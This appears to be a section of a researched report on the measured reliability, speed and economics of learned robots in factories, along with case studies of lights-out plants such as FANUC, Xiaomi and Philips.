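### Comparison with people

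On its product page *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Google DeepMind claims "human-level dexterity" for its latest model but gives no figures. A model that succeeds in 40% of its attempts to fold trousers does not have human-level dexterity. In July, Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at DeepMind, had called true dexterity a distant goal, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

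In one DeepMind test, the planner ER 2 gave instructions either to a VLA or to a person operating a robot by remote control. It scored 74.0% with the person, 60.0% with the VLA on a real robot and 42.9% with a VLA in simulation. Utomo attributes the difference to people filling in what an instruction leaves out and recovering from bad grasps. If the tasks were the same in each case, the VLA accounts for roughly 14 points of lost performance on the real robot. The 26% that went wrong even with a person at the controls must come mostly from the planner, the robot's body or the remote-control equipment, and a better VLA alone wouldn't fix those failures.

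There is less data on speed. Parada acknowledged in July that the robots still had to move faster, and The Next Web describes them pausing over moves that people make without thinking. The 20% to 30% gain in November is relative to an earlier model, so a job that took 60 seconds would now take 46 to 50. It doesn't show how the robots compare with people. The video of Figure's humanoid folding towels allows a rough comparison. The robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels, an average of more than 75 seconds each. If a person takes about ten seconds, the robot took more than seven times as long.

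The table below groups the tasks by their latest measured success rate, with cut-offs at 85% and 50%. "Dependable" refers only to performance in a laboratory.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Dependable (85% or more) | Serving with tongs; closing a hinged lid; unscrewing a bulb; precise insertion with grippers; folding T-shirts and shorts after practice |
| Partial (50% to 84%) | Picking up from shelves and tables; general pick and place; kitting with varied tools; taking down a cup; untying a bow; hanging up a cardigan; sweeping into a dustpan |
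| Mostly fails (below 50%) | Picking up from the floor with a humanoid; tying a rubbish bag; handling a ziplock bag; folding trousers; screwing in a bulb |

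## From laboratory success rates to production lines

A robot that succeeds in 96% of its attempts is dependable by laboratory standards. At a factory station with a 30-second cycle, it makes 120 attempts an hour and fails about five times (0.04 × 120 = 4.8), so somebody has to deal with a dropped or misplaced part every 12 or 13 minutes.

The chance of a failure also grows with each added station. If a product needs 20 such steps, each with a 96% chance of success, and failures are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.96<sup>20</sup>, or 44%. At 99.9% per step, it is 98%.

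| Success rate | Failures per hour at 120 cycles | Average time between failures | Chance that 20 steps in a row succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12 | 5 minutes | 12% |
| 96% | 4.8 | 12.5 minutes | 44% |
| 99% | 1.2 | 50 minutes | 82% |
| 99.9% | 0.12 | about 8 hours | 98% |
| 99.99% | 0.012 | about 83 hours | 99.8% |

A small laboratory test isn't enough to place a robot in this table. A robot with a true success rate of 90% has a 7% chance of succeeding in all 25 trials.

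The output lost to a failure depends on how long it stops production. Suppose all 20 stations move in step, and one person clears each failure in two minutes while the whole line waits. If each station succeeds 96% of the time, there are on average 0.8 failures in every 30-second cycle, which stop the line for 1.6 minutes. The line therefore runs for half a minute out of every 2.1 minutes, or 24% of the time. At a 99.9% success rate, it runs 93% of the time. Factories reduce these losses by keeping a few extra workpieces between stations, so the next station can keep working during a short stop.

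### Recovery and interventions

A robot that detects a dropped bracket can try again. If the second attempt is as likely to work as the first, both fail only 0.16% of the time (0.04 × 0.04), and the station needs help once every five hours instead of five times an hour. But the second attempt often fails for the same reason as the first. A bracket lying flat in the corner of a bin is just as hard to grip the next time, and retrying does not fix a part with a bent pin.

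The robot also has to detect its own failures. Google designed its planner model ER 2 to judge success from live video instead of still pictures, to catch failures while the task is under way. But if its 82.4% accuracy applied equally to successes and failures, it would raise about 20 false alarms an hour at this station, four times the number of real failures. A simple sensor can be more reliable for a fixed job. For example, a scale under the tray can confirm that the bracket has arrived.

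A person has to intervene when the robot can't fix a problem itself. At 4.8 interventions an hour and two minutes each, a robot takes up almost ten minutes of somebody's time every hour. One person could look after six robots at most, and fewer in practice because two robots will sometimes need help at once.

### Overall equipment effectiveness

Factories combine stops, speed and defects in one measure, overall equipment effectiveness (OEE):

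OEE = availability × performance × quality

- Availability is the running time divided by the planned production time.
- Performance is the ideal cycle time multiplied by the number of units made, divided by the running time.
- Quality is the number of good units divided by the number made.

Most of the terms cancel, which leaves the number of good units multiplied by the ideal cycle time, divided by the planned time.

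The station with a 96% success rate and two-minute stops runs for 414 of the 480 minutes in an eight-hour shift, so its availability is 86%. If it works at full speed and 1% of the units are defective, its OEE is 85%. If the robot needs 60 seconds per unit instead of 30, it stops half as often and availability rises to 93%, but performance drops to 50% and OEE to 46%.

The ideal cycle time used to calculate overall equipment effectiveness (OEE) has to be the one the production line requires. A maker that used its robot's own best speed instead could report a high OEE for a robot that works far too slowly for the line.

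### Humanoids in car plants

Google DeepMind, the humanoid maker Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz tested Apollo 2 humanoids at plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robots did kitting, which meant picking loose metal brackets out of bulk bins and putting them in containers in the order the line needed them. ER kept track of the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5, the VLA, moved the arms and hands. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the project as a proof of concept.

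The companies did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the line ran, according to ifeng. The uncertainty in the 96% success rate depends on the number of attempts. With 24 successes in 25 attempts, the 95% interval would be 80% to 99%, and with 960 in 1,000 it would be 95% to 97%. The rate's meaning also depends on what counts as a success. If it refers to single brackets and a container holds ten, the robot fills only about two-thirds of the containers without a mistake.

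Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said performance improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and dropped only slightly on the real line. If so, the remaining failures come mainly from the task or the robot rather than the factory.

BMW's trial in Spartanburg, South Carolina, lasted much longer. In 2025 Figure's humanoid Figure 02 took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a welding fixture, three per cycle, for ordinary industrial robots to weld. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* sets out three targets:

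- a cycle time of 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading
- all three parts placed correctly in more than 99% of cycles
- no interventions during a shift

To place all three parts correctly in 99% of cycles, the robot has to place each one to within five millimetres about 99.7% of the time. It can complete about 430 cycles in a ten-hour shift, so the 99% target still allows about four failed cycles. The robot would have to correct those itself to finish the shift without an intervention.

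Figure doesn't report the rates it achieved against these targets, but its totals allow an estimate of the speed. The robot loaded more than 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours of running. At three parts per cycle, that is about 30,000 cycles, or one every 150 seconds. This is about 56% of the more than 53,000 cycles it could have completed in 1,250 hours at the target of 84 seconds each. The robot may have worked faster than this average, since the running time may include early tests and waiting for the line. The forearm, where Figure had packed moving cables and a circuit board into a tight, hot space, failed more often than any other part.

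Figure describes the last stage as a full deployment on an active line, while BMW Group calls the whole project a pilot. BMW chose the body shop as an easier place to start than final assembly because it was already highly automated and its staff were used to new machines. The company found that movements trained in the laboratory transferred to shift work faster than expected, and Cardenas found much the same at Mercedes.

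In June 2026 BMW announced a second project at Spartanburg. Figure 03, the next model, is to pick unsorted components out of large containers and arrange them in a trolley, a common job in car plants (Torka, *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*). Two months later Ulrich Wieland, the plant's logistics chief, told the New York Times that the robots are "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*. BMW also planned to start a pilot at its Leipzig plant in the summer, using AEON, a wheeled humanoid from Hexagon, in battery assembly and component manufacturing.

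Other carmakers have published less. Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, plans to use its robots to organise parts for human assembly workers, according to Carscoops. Tesla still uses its Optimus humanoids mostly for testing and data collection, so they are not yet evidence of useful factory work.

### Tablets and fabric

The best published success rates come from electronics. The G2, made by the Chinese company AgiBot, has a humanoid upper body on a wheeled base. In one trial at an electronics manufacturer, it completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, an average of one every 12.6 seconds, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), which calls the maker PIABOT.

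A run without errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the robot fails with probability *p* at each task, the chance of *n* tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>2,283</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 2,283 ≈ 0.13%

A robot at that bound would average about three errors per eight-hour shift, but would still finish one shift in 20 without an error. So the trial suggests that the G2 fails less often than once every two to three hours. A factory would need about a week of error-free shifts to show that the robot fails less than once every two days.

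AgiBot then ran a longer test, broadcasting several G2s at work for six days in a Nanchang tablet factory owned by the contract manufacturer Longcheer. The robots helped inspect tablets, sorted out defective ones and moved materials. Wojciechowska (2026), in *Roboty humanoidalne zmieniają przemysł. AGIBOT G2 udowadnia skuteczność w prawdziwej fabryce!*, reports 64,828 tasks in just over 64 hours, 17,625 tablets and a success rate of 99.99%. That rate implies about six failures, or roughly one every ten hours across all the robots.

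The 64 hours were spread over six days, which comes to less than 11 hours a day, so the robots must have had breaks, although Wojciechowska describes the hours as uninterrupted. IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* reports that a separate G2 run at Longcheer lasted 140 hours without a break, with a success rate of 99.9%. The lower of the two success rates means ten times as many failures, even though the rates look almost the same.

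Tablets are among the easiest objects for a robot to handle because they are flat, rigid and identical. Another G2 cut threads into holes in aluminium seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. These results show that robots trained with machine learning can reach factory reliability when the parts hardly vary, which is also when conventional automation works best.

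Fabric is much harder to handle. Aitu, a sewing equipment maker in Zhejiang, is testing robots that separate pieces of cloth and line them up for sewing machines. For one type of garment and one fabric, the robots separate the pieces 97% of the time, and more than 98% of the sewing meets quality standards. Lou Lingtong, Aitu's general manager, compares handling fabric to picking up tofu, because too much force deforms it and too little fails to hold it. Several clothing manufacturers are running production trials of the robots. Lou says the robots do single processes well but can't run a whole production flow without people.

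### Paid work and hidden helpers

Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stows goods, and Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads boxes from containers, already do useful work in warehouses, though neither is a humanoid. *Where autonomy works*, a review of robot performance by the independent research group Epoch AI, estimates from interviews with roboticists that such warehouse robots are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. Vulcan works at close to human speed in an area without people and calls for help when it can't handle an item. Stretch appears to be faster than people, but an employee has to bring it to the right place.

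Digit, made by the American company Agility Robotics, has the longest record of paid work of any humanoid robot. *Bodies, Brains and the Real World* (Shimel, 2026) reports that it has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage boxes) at a site run by the logistics company GXO. Digit also handles bearing parts at a Schaeffler factory in South Carolina. IIoT World reports more than 65,000 operating hours at customers' sites and over $300 million in multi-year orders for the next version. The orders show that customers expect the robot to be worth its price, but the tote and hour counts don't show how often a person had to help it.

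In accounts published by Physical Intelligence (2026), two companies that use its models are unusually open about employing staff who step in remotely. Weave folds laundry at a laundromat in San Francisco, and Ultra packs online orders in customers' warehouses. When Weave's own recordings were added to the model's pretraining data, interventions fell by half and missed grasps by 42%.

Ultra's robot packed orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that figure is a share of time, which is how Weave measures autonomy, a person controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. In principle, one operator could cover 27 robots if no two needed help at once. But with just 20 robots that need help at random moments, two or more would need it at once about 16% of the time, and all but one of those would have to wait.

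Remote human help can be a good service for a customer, since the orders go out correctly either way. It becomes misleading when a company presents the result as the robot's own work. Viewers can't tell from a video whether a person is steering the robot from another room, and a success rate that includes remote rescues measures the robot and its human helpers together. Newman (2026) adds in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a demonstration may be the one success in 100 attempts, or may be edited to hide pauses and failures. A long uncut broadcast such as AgiBot's solves the editing problem, but viewers still can't see a remote operator. To compare robots fairly, a buyer would need to know how many times per hour people intervene, both on site and remotely.

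| Robot | Work | Status | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch | Unloading boxes | Commercial use | Over 99% reliability (estimate) |
| Digit | Moving totes and parts | Paid work | 65,000 operating hours |
| Ultra's robots | Packing orders | Paid work | 96.4% autonomy, with remote help |
| Weave's robots | Folding laundry | Paid work | Interventions halved, with remote help |
| AgiBot G2 | Handling tablets | Broadcast from a working line | 99.99% success |
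| Aitu's robots | Separating fabric | Production trials | 97% success on one fabric |
| Figure 02 | Loading sheet metal | Completed pilot | 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours |
| Apollo 2 | Kitting brackets | Proof of concept | 96% success |

Factories are still a small market for humanoid robots. The market research firm Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026. Only 12.8% went into manufacturing and 4.9% into warehousing and logistics, together fewer than 4,000 robots, according to Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling* (2026). A third went into entertainment.

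### How long a robot takes to pay for itself

A factory can estimate the payback time with a simple formula:

payback time = *C* ÷ (*V* − *R*)

*C* is the cost of buying and installing the robot, *V* is the value of the labour it replaces each month, and *R* is the monthly cost of running it, including maintenance and the time of people who help it.

Aitu estimates that its robot could pay for itself in about 18 months at its current efficiency. To see how fragile such an estimate is, suppose the robot costs 180,000 yuan (about $25,000) upfront and 2,000 yuan a month to run, and replaces a worker who costs 12,000 yuan a month. These invented amounts give a net saving of 10,000 yuan a month, and so the same 18 months.

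| Case | Labour replaced per month | Running cost per month | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aitu's estimate | 12,000 yuan | 2,000 yuan | 18 months |
| Half speed | 6,000 yuan | 2,000 yuan | 45 months |
| Frequent interventions | 12,000 yuan | 5,000 yuan | 26 months |
| Half speed and frequent interventions | 6,000 yuan | 3,500 yuan | 72 months |
| Half speed, two shifts a day | 12,000 yuan | 4,000 yuan | 23 months |

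In the third case, the robot needs seven or eight two-minute interventions an hour, which take up a quarter of a worker's time. In the fourth, it needs half as many because it completes half as many cycles.

Running a robot at half speed more than doubles its payback time because running costs don't fall in proportion. A second shift makes up for most of that. Epoch AI similarly argues that speed isn't the main obstacle, since a robot can make up for being slower than a person by working 20 hours a day. Longer hours help with kitting or packing, where the robot can build up a stock overnight, but a station on a moving line has to keep pace with the others. Two half-speed robots could share the work, but the factory would have to pay for both, and the payback time would again be 45 months.

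Half speed is a realistic or even generous assumption for today's humanoids. The Walker S2, made by the Chinese company UBTech, is 30% to 50% as productive as a person on selected tasks, according to a Financial Times figure that Shimel cites. Agility has put the cost of Digit at $10 to $25 an hour, while an entry-level job at the Schaeffler factory pays $20 an hour. At half a person's productivity, even a robot that costs $10 an hour would cost $20 for each hour of human work it replaced.

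Replacing worn hands can cost more than the robot saves in wages. A hand that costs 100,000 yuan and lasts ten weeks, as in Zhang's industry estimate, adds about 43,000 yuan a month, more than three times the wage in this example. The calculation also assumes that the work stays the same for 18 months, but clothing factories change fabrics often, and Aitu's 97% applies to one fabric.

### Are narrow stations enough?

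Robots can spread through factories without general skill, as 5 million conventional industrial robots already have. A factory that can't find workers for one job benefits from a robot that does only that job, and Lou says that far more garment workers retire or leave each year than robots replace. The factory can also arrange the station to suit the robot, such as by keeping the lighting and the bin's position fixed. For this reason, Epoch AI accepts that robots may still be useful in some warehouses and factories even if they can't transfer their skills to new objects or places.

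However, the more a factory simplifies a station, the less it needs a learned robot. Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, says humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". Sterling Anderson, General Motors' product chief, thinks hands are useful in a factory but doubts that legs are. Huang (2026) reports in *AI and robots force an auto industry reckoning* that most manufacturers still prefer task-specific tools and collaborative machines, which promise steadier gains. The natural market for learned robots is therefore jobs that vary too much for a fixed program but not so much that the robot keeps failing. Kitting, packing and handling fabric may all be in that range.

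The argument against rapid spread is that the last few per cent of reliability are the hardest to gain. To go from 96% to 99.9%, a robot has to fail one-fortieth as often, which means halving its failure rate more than five times. Physical Intelligence's practice method roughly halved the failure rate once on its harder tasks. The remaining failures also tend to have many different causes. Xinhua mentions reflections and dust that interfere with the cameras, and heat and wear from continuous running. People cope with such unexpected problems far better. Kanishka Rao, the DeepMind robotics director, says people adjust after one or two mistakes, while robots learn much less efficiently (The Next Web).

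Some makers are cautious too. Wang Xingxing, who founded the humanoid maker Unitree, says its robots in car factories do only simple assembly, work less efficiently than people and need retraining for every new task. Wang expects the "ChatGPT moment" for robots to be at least two to three years away and possibly ten. Brooks goes further and calls Musk's vision of humanoid assistants "pure fantasy thinking" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*). But a general assistant is much harder to build than a machine that fills trays with brackets, so Brooks could be right about assistants and robot stations built for narrow tasks could still spread quickly.

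For now, the evidence favours the narrow case. AgiBot's results suggest that the last few per cent are achievable for rigid, identical parts, and Ultra's customers already pay for a robot that needs occasional help. How fast such stations spread will depend largely on how much work it takes to set up each new one. If retraining takes four days, as it did for Almond's deburring robot, a factory could convert dozens of jobs in a year. If each job needs months of engineering to get from 96% to 99.9%, learned robots will face much the same bottleneck as conventional ones. Lou expects the industry to spend 2026 to 2028 proving robots in individual processes, and to start combining them across several tasks on a larger scale between 2028 and 2030.

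## Factories that run without workers on the floor

Lights-out factories, or dark factories, get their name because the machines don't need lighting. Most run through the night without learned controllers. Their engineers extended the fixed-program approach from single stations to the whole plant, so every part arrives in the right place and the right way up.

### How a lights-out factory works

Preparing a factory to run without workers starts with designing the product for machine assembly. Such a product has few parts, and they stack from above, so a simple arm can place each one with a straight downward movement. Tapered edges guide a pin into its hole even if the arm is half a millimetre off, and snap fittings replace screws. IBM's Proprinter, a computer printer from 1985, snapped together this way so that robots could build it. The same design made it quick to assemble by hand, which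 removed much of the reason for using robots.

Feeders line up small parts. Larger parts travel on pallets, metal plates with pins that hold the part in a precisely known position. Conveyors carry the pallets along fixed routes, and automatic guided vehicles (AGVs) take them from one area to another. Chip factories similarly move wafers in sealed boxes on overhead tracks.

Each cell, a small group of machines and robots that does one stage of the work, has a programmable logic controller (PLC). This is a rugged computer that reads the cell's sensors every few milliseconds, checks a list of conditions and switches motors and valves. A condition for a clamp might be:

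close if (part present) AND (gripper open) AND (arm clear)

If a sensor doesn't confirm within two seconds that the clamp has closed, the programmable logic controller stops the cell and raises an alarm. This keeps one crooked part from breaking a tool or causing a hundred defects, but the cell stays stopped until a person or another machine clears the fault.

A production-control system above the PLCs holds the list of orders. It checks that the warehouse has the material, sends a vehicle to fetch it, loads the right program into each machine and records the finished parts.

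### One casting's route through a plant

FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and factory controls, machines parts for its own robots at a plant near Mount Tsukuba. The table shows the steps one metal casting goes through there, based on FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* and, for the last row, on FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*. The right-hand column lists work that people still commonly do in such plants, though FANUC may have automated some of it.

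| Stage | What the machines do | Where a person may still act |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving | A robot picks the casting from a pile with a magnet or suction | Unloading lorries; removing castings the robot can't grip |
| Loading | A camera finds the casting, and a robot puts it in a fixture | Building and changing fixtures |
| Machining | A CNC machine, which follows a computer program, cuts it to shape | Testing new programs; replacing broken tools |
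| Finishing | A large robot holds the part while a small one removes rough edges | Adjusting the process when the edges vary |
| Measuring | A machine checks the dimensions | Visual inspection and screw inspection, which FANUC still finds hard to automate |
| Assembly | A conveyor takes the part to the robot factory next door | Routing cables; fitting awkward units |
| Testing and shipping | Finished robots travel to a test area and run through their tests | Final inspection; repairs; packing |

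FANUC's Tsukuba factory has 13 machining cells, each with four to six machine tools and an equal number of robots. If a camera fails to find a part, the cell repeats the step instead of stopping. FANUC says preventing such minor stoppages is "key to factory operation", because in an empty building a missed part can halt production for as many hours as a broken motor.

### How long a plant can run alone

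An unattended run ends when supplies run out or something jams. If each casting takes 12 minutes to machine and the cell is stocked with 300, it can run for 60 hours, from Friday evening to Monday morning. Tools also wear out and cutting fluid runs low. FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* describes a plant that automatically replenishes the fluid and changes the jaws that hold parts in its lathes.

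Faults are harder to plan for. If a cell needs human help at random, once every *M* hours on average, its chance of running for *T* hours without help is

*P* = e<sup>−*T*/*M*</sup>

A cell has a 90% chance of running through a 60-hour weekend without help if it needs help, on average, only once every 570 hours or so. To have the same chance of completing a 30-day run, it must average about 6,800 hours, or more than nine months, between requests for help.

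A plant can tolerate less reliable cells if they don't depend on each other. Suppose each of 13 independent cells needs help every 100 hours on average. Some will stop before Monday, but together they will still produce about 75% of their full weekend output. If 13 equally reliable stations form a single line with no stock between them, the first fault stops the whole line, on average after less than eight hours, and output falls to about 13% of the full weekend total. This is one reason machining, where cells can often work independently, suits unattended running much better than assembly.

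### FANUC's robot factories

According to a popular account, FANUC's robots build other robots for 30 days at a time without people. The number probably comes from a real system, because *Direct input and output system* (Kusuda, 2008) describes FANUC's method of "720 h unattended continuous manufacturing", or 30 days. Kusuda gives much of the credit to a material-handling system from another company, Seibu Electric, but bases this on an interview with that system's inventor.

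FANUC now makes narrower claims. It says its machining cells run unmanned for "long hours, including nights and weekends", and that robots do all the work on servo amplifiers, the units that power the motors. But people work alongside collaborative robots to assemble machine-tool spindles and the heavy parts of other machines. For the robots it builds, FANUC describes automatic transport and testing after assembly, but doesn't claim that assembly runs for weeks without people.

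FANUC doesn't give staff numbers for its plants. BLDGBLOG (2010), an architecture blog, quotes a Businessweek article in which someone recalls seeing perhaps four people on a factory floor the size of a football field, but this is only an impression of one floor. Output is better documented. According to IFR, FANUC was making about 8,000 robots a month, or 11 an hour around the clock, when it built its 750,000th.

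FANUC's sheet-metal plant shows how slowly a factory moves toward running without workers. The company opened it in 2000 to make cabinets for robot controllers, as its first attempt at full automation. FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* acknowledges that the first building handled parts inefficiently and had too many minor stoppages. In 2011 the company added a second building with a new layout, stores of parts between machines, and cameras on the robots. A third building in 2016 added inspections to catch more defects. FANUC has since rebuilt the first building, replacing some cabled devices with wireless ones to avoid cable trouble and installing machines that clean the dies. Even after two decades, its stated goal is to run for long hours "with minimal staff".

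### Xiaomi's phone factory

The best-known Chinese dark factory is the one Xiaomi opened in Beijing's Changping district in 2024. *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Huy Duc, 2026) describes it based on the company's material. The factory cost 2.4 billion yuan (about $343 million) and has 11 lines. Machines place components on circuit boards, and robots test the boards, stick on cushioning and steel plates, and fit the phones' back covers. Software adjusts the pump pressure when the weather changes the thickness of the glue. People load components into the placement machines and move finished phones to the packaging equipment.

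How automated the factory is depends on what Xiaomi counts. New Atlas quotes its founder, Lei Jun, as saying that "100% of the key processes are automated", but Xiaomi decides which processes are key. The company says 81% of the whole production line is automated, according to SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone*, which adds that people still supervise and maintain the machines. When the plant opened, Xinhua's *China's Xiaomi opens new factory in Beijing* (2024) said robots did "the majority" of the work. None of these accounts says how many people work there or gives the longest run without human help.

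The plant's famous production speeds are also doubtful. Xiaomi puts its capacity at about 10 million phones a year, or one every 3.15 seconds. The company's marketing figure of one phone a second would mean 31.5 million a year. The six seconds in Huy Duc's headline can't be the time one phone spends in production, because that includes long tests. It also can't be the rate of each line, because 11 lines at that rate would make almost 58 million phones a year.

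Jin (2026) reports in *Xiaomi показала завод будущего, который учится и становится умнее* that Xiaomi's iBrain software has cut the time to fix faults from two hours to three minutes. That would be a large gain for a plant with few technicians. But software can fix a fault quickly only if changing a setting is enough, and someone still has to remove a jammed part.

### Philips's shaver plant

Philips automated assembly, including some wiring, at its factory in Drachten, the Netherlands. *Skilled work, without the worker* (Markoff, 2012) describes 128 robot arms working there three shifts a day, every day of the year. One arm put three bends in two connector wires and slipped the ends into tiny holes. It needed no learned dexterity because the wires were short and always the same.

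The Philips plant at Drachten had several dozen workers per shift, including some who supervised the robots. That was about a tenth as many as at its sister plant in Zhuhai, China. Covering all 168 hours of a week takes about five crews, so 40 people per shift would mean about 200 on the payroll. Philips still needed such crews in November 2025, when the staffing agency Randstad (2025) advertised for process operators at Drachten to work a five-shift rota on moulding machines and assembly lines. Philips says the whole site has over 1,500 employees, but that includes product developers.

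Sources disagree about how flexible the robots are. Binne Visser, who managed the line, told Markoff that Philips could use them to make "any consumer device in the world". A sales director at Adept, which makes robots and part feeders, told Assembly Magazine that changing products took only a few minutes of teaching. But EFFRA's *Consumer goods sector*, a project description from a European factory research association, reports that the order of steps can't change and that each line makes only one to three very similar products. The measures that made the process stable had removed most of the robots' flexibility. The project was meant to solve this problem, which was a reason to stress it, but the description is more specific than the other accounts and fits how such lines work.

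Automation didn't keep all of Philips's production in the Netherlands. About 400 jobs at its Drachten site disappeared in two years after the company moved some production to Indonesia and China, according to DutchNews.nl's *Philips cuts more jobs than expected in the Netherlands* (2025).

### Newer dark factories in China

Most reports on China's newer dark factories come from state media or repeat company figures. The clearest staffing figure is for a 480-metre line in Zhuhai where Gree makes the outdoor units of air conditioners. Xinhua's *Smart manufacturing brings about AI-native factories in China* (2026) reports that the line is 80% automated and still needs 20 people, down from more than 70.

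The same article describes a TCL site in Guangzhou where an air conditioner leaves an "unmanned assembly line" every seven seconds. TCL expected to make about four million units there in 2026, half the site's designed capacity. All About Industries reports that moulding and sheet-metal work at a similar Xiaomi plant in Wuhan run without human intervention "under normal conditions", which excludes faults.

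Machining is again the simplest case. Journalists who visited a Shenyang Machine Tool workshop at ten at night saw automated guided vehicles bringing parts to more than ten large machine tools, with almost nobody around (Xinhua, *探访“黑灯工厂”*, 2026). The workshop can run around the clock. Previously, each worker looked after one or two machines and loaded them by hand. The journalists also visited an ore-processing plant owned by the steelmaker Ansteel, where two huge mills grind the ore and staff still control everything, but from a room two kilometres away.

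| Plant | What runs with few or no people | Unattended running | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| FANUC, Japan | Machining | Nights and weekends | About four on one floor (2010) |
| Xiaomi phones, Beijing | 81% of the production line | – | Load components, supervise, maintain |
| Philips, Drachten | Shaver assembly | None; crews on every shift | Several dozen per shift (2012) |
| Gree, Zhuhai | 80% of one line | – | 20 on the line |
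| TCL, Guangzhou | Air-conditioner assembly | – | – |
| Xiaomi appliances, Wuhan | Moulding and sheet metal | "Under normal conditions" | "Very few" |
| Shenyang Machine Tool | Loading and machining | Up to 24 hours a day | – |
| Ansteel | Ore grinding | – | In a control room 2 km away |

(A dash means that the reports give no figure.)

China's official count of smart factories doesn't show how many run without workers. By December 2026 the country had more than 750 "excellence-level" and 49 "pioneer-level" smart factories, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Now Has 1,260 5G Factories and AI Agents Running Assembly Lines* (2026). Beijing Daily (2026) reports that a factory must use AI in at least 60% of the listed applications to reach the pioneer level. The criteria it describes concern technology and performance, not whether anyone works on the floor.

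### General Motors, Tesla and Adidas

General Motors spent tens of billions of dollars in the 1980s on new plants and equipment, much of it on automation. Its Detroit-Hamtramck plant opened in 1985 with about 260 robots. Some of the painting robots sprayed each other, and months later the line still made only about half of the 60 cars an hour that GM had planned. At a plant GM ran jointly with Toyota in Fremont, California, Toyota's way of organising the work achieved more than GM's robots did, with much less new technology. Fremont needed 19 hours of labour per car, against 31 at GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, according to *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990) by Womack, Jones and Roos.

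Tesla later bought the Fremont plant and tried to automate much of the Model 3's production. Elon Musk had promised 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017, but Tesla reached that rate only at the end of June 2018. Tesla tore out a complex network of conveyors that was supposed to bring parts to the line. At its battery factory, robots kept failing to pick up the fluffy glass-fibre mats that went on top of the battery pack. Tests then showed that the mats made no audible difference in the car, so Tesla dropped them. Musk called the excessive automation a mistake and wrote that "humans are underrated". To reach its target, the company added an assembly line in a tent, where people did most of the work.

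Adidas built two Speedfactories, in Ansbach, Germany, and in Atlanta, to make shoes quickly and close to its customers. Each was meant to produce about 500,000 pairs a year, while the whole company sold around 400 million. The factories made mostly running shoes with knitted uppers, because other kinds of shoe needed different processes. In November 2019 Adidas announced that it would close both and use the technology at suppliers in Asia. The machines worked, but they made too few kinds of shoe to justify separate factories.

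### What learned controllers change

Small differences between parts can make a fixed program fail even when every part is within its limits. If five parts stack up and each can be off by 0.1 millimetres, the last one can be off by 0.5 millimetres in the worst case, or about 0.22 if the errors are random and partly cancel out. A person presses on the part until it fits. The roboticist Bran Ferren told Markoff that people are good at figuring out how to "wiggle the radiator in", and that this was still hard for robots.

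Vision has eased part of this problem. At a TCL television plant in Huizhou, a robot with 3D cameras and AI plugs in signal connectors, a job that people used to do. Zhang (2026), in *Inside China's factories, computing power is reshaping manufacturing*, reports that the robot has helped the plant reach a product pass rate of 99.8%. Television sockets are easy to see, but fitting a hose behind an engine depends on touch, which most learned controllers lack. Some robots respond to force, though. 辛 (2026), in *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单*, describes a Xiaomi humanoid that shifts its hand when it detects resistance.

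Learned controllers help most with variety, because a robot that can pick loose parts from a bin doesn't need a separate feeder for each kind. They help less with changeovers. Almond's four days of recording and training replaced some programming, but a new product still needs its own moulds, fixtures and quality checks. At Xiaomi's car plant in Beijing, the paint shop takes up to 40 minutes to change colour, and better robot software wouldn't clean the paint system any faster. If the whole line had to wait that long, the plant would build over 30 fewer cars at its rate of one every 76 seconds. The Dutch research institute TNO considers unattended production of small batches feasible, but warns in *Productivity* that it requires a major automation effort and a longer lead time.

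Recovery from faults is also improving, at least for faults that engineers expect. TNO's *Scale up* describes a robot that uses a neural network to find fallen bottles on a conveyor and removes them while the line keeps moving. An unforeseen fault can be very expensive in an empty building. In *Working Without Workers*, an older newspaper article, a Mr. Sodhi describes a company that lost its profit for the quarter in one night, after which staff arrived to find things all over the floor.

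A learned controller also introduces its own failures. At 120 cycles an hour, a station completes 7,200 cycles in a 60-hour weekend. For a 90% chance of finishing the weekend without an unrecovered failure, it has to succeed on 99.9985% of cycles. At 99.99%, the rate reported for AgiBot's tablet-handling robots, it would stop at least once on about half of all weekends. Learned robots can therefore take over much of the day shift's work before a factory can safely leave them unattended at night.

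### The trade-off between volume and variety

Full automation pays when a factory makes enough of the same thing. As a rough rule, it needs

*N* × *s* > *F* + *k* × *V*

*N* is the number of units the line makes over its life, and *s* is the saving per unit. *F* is the cost of the shared equipment, *k* is the number of product variants, and *V* is the tooling and engineering cost per variant.

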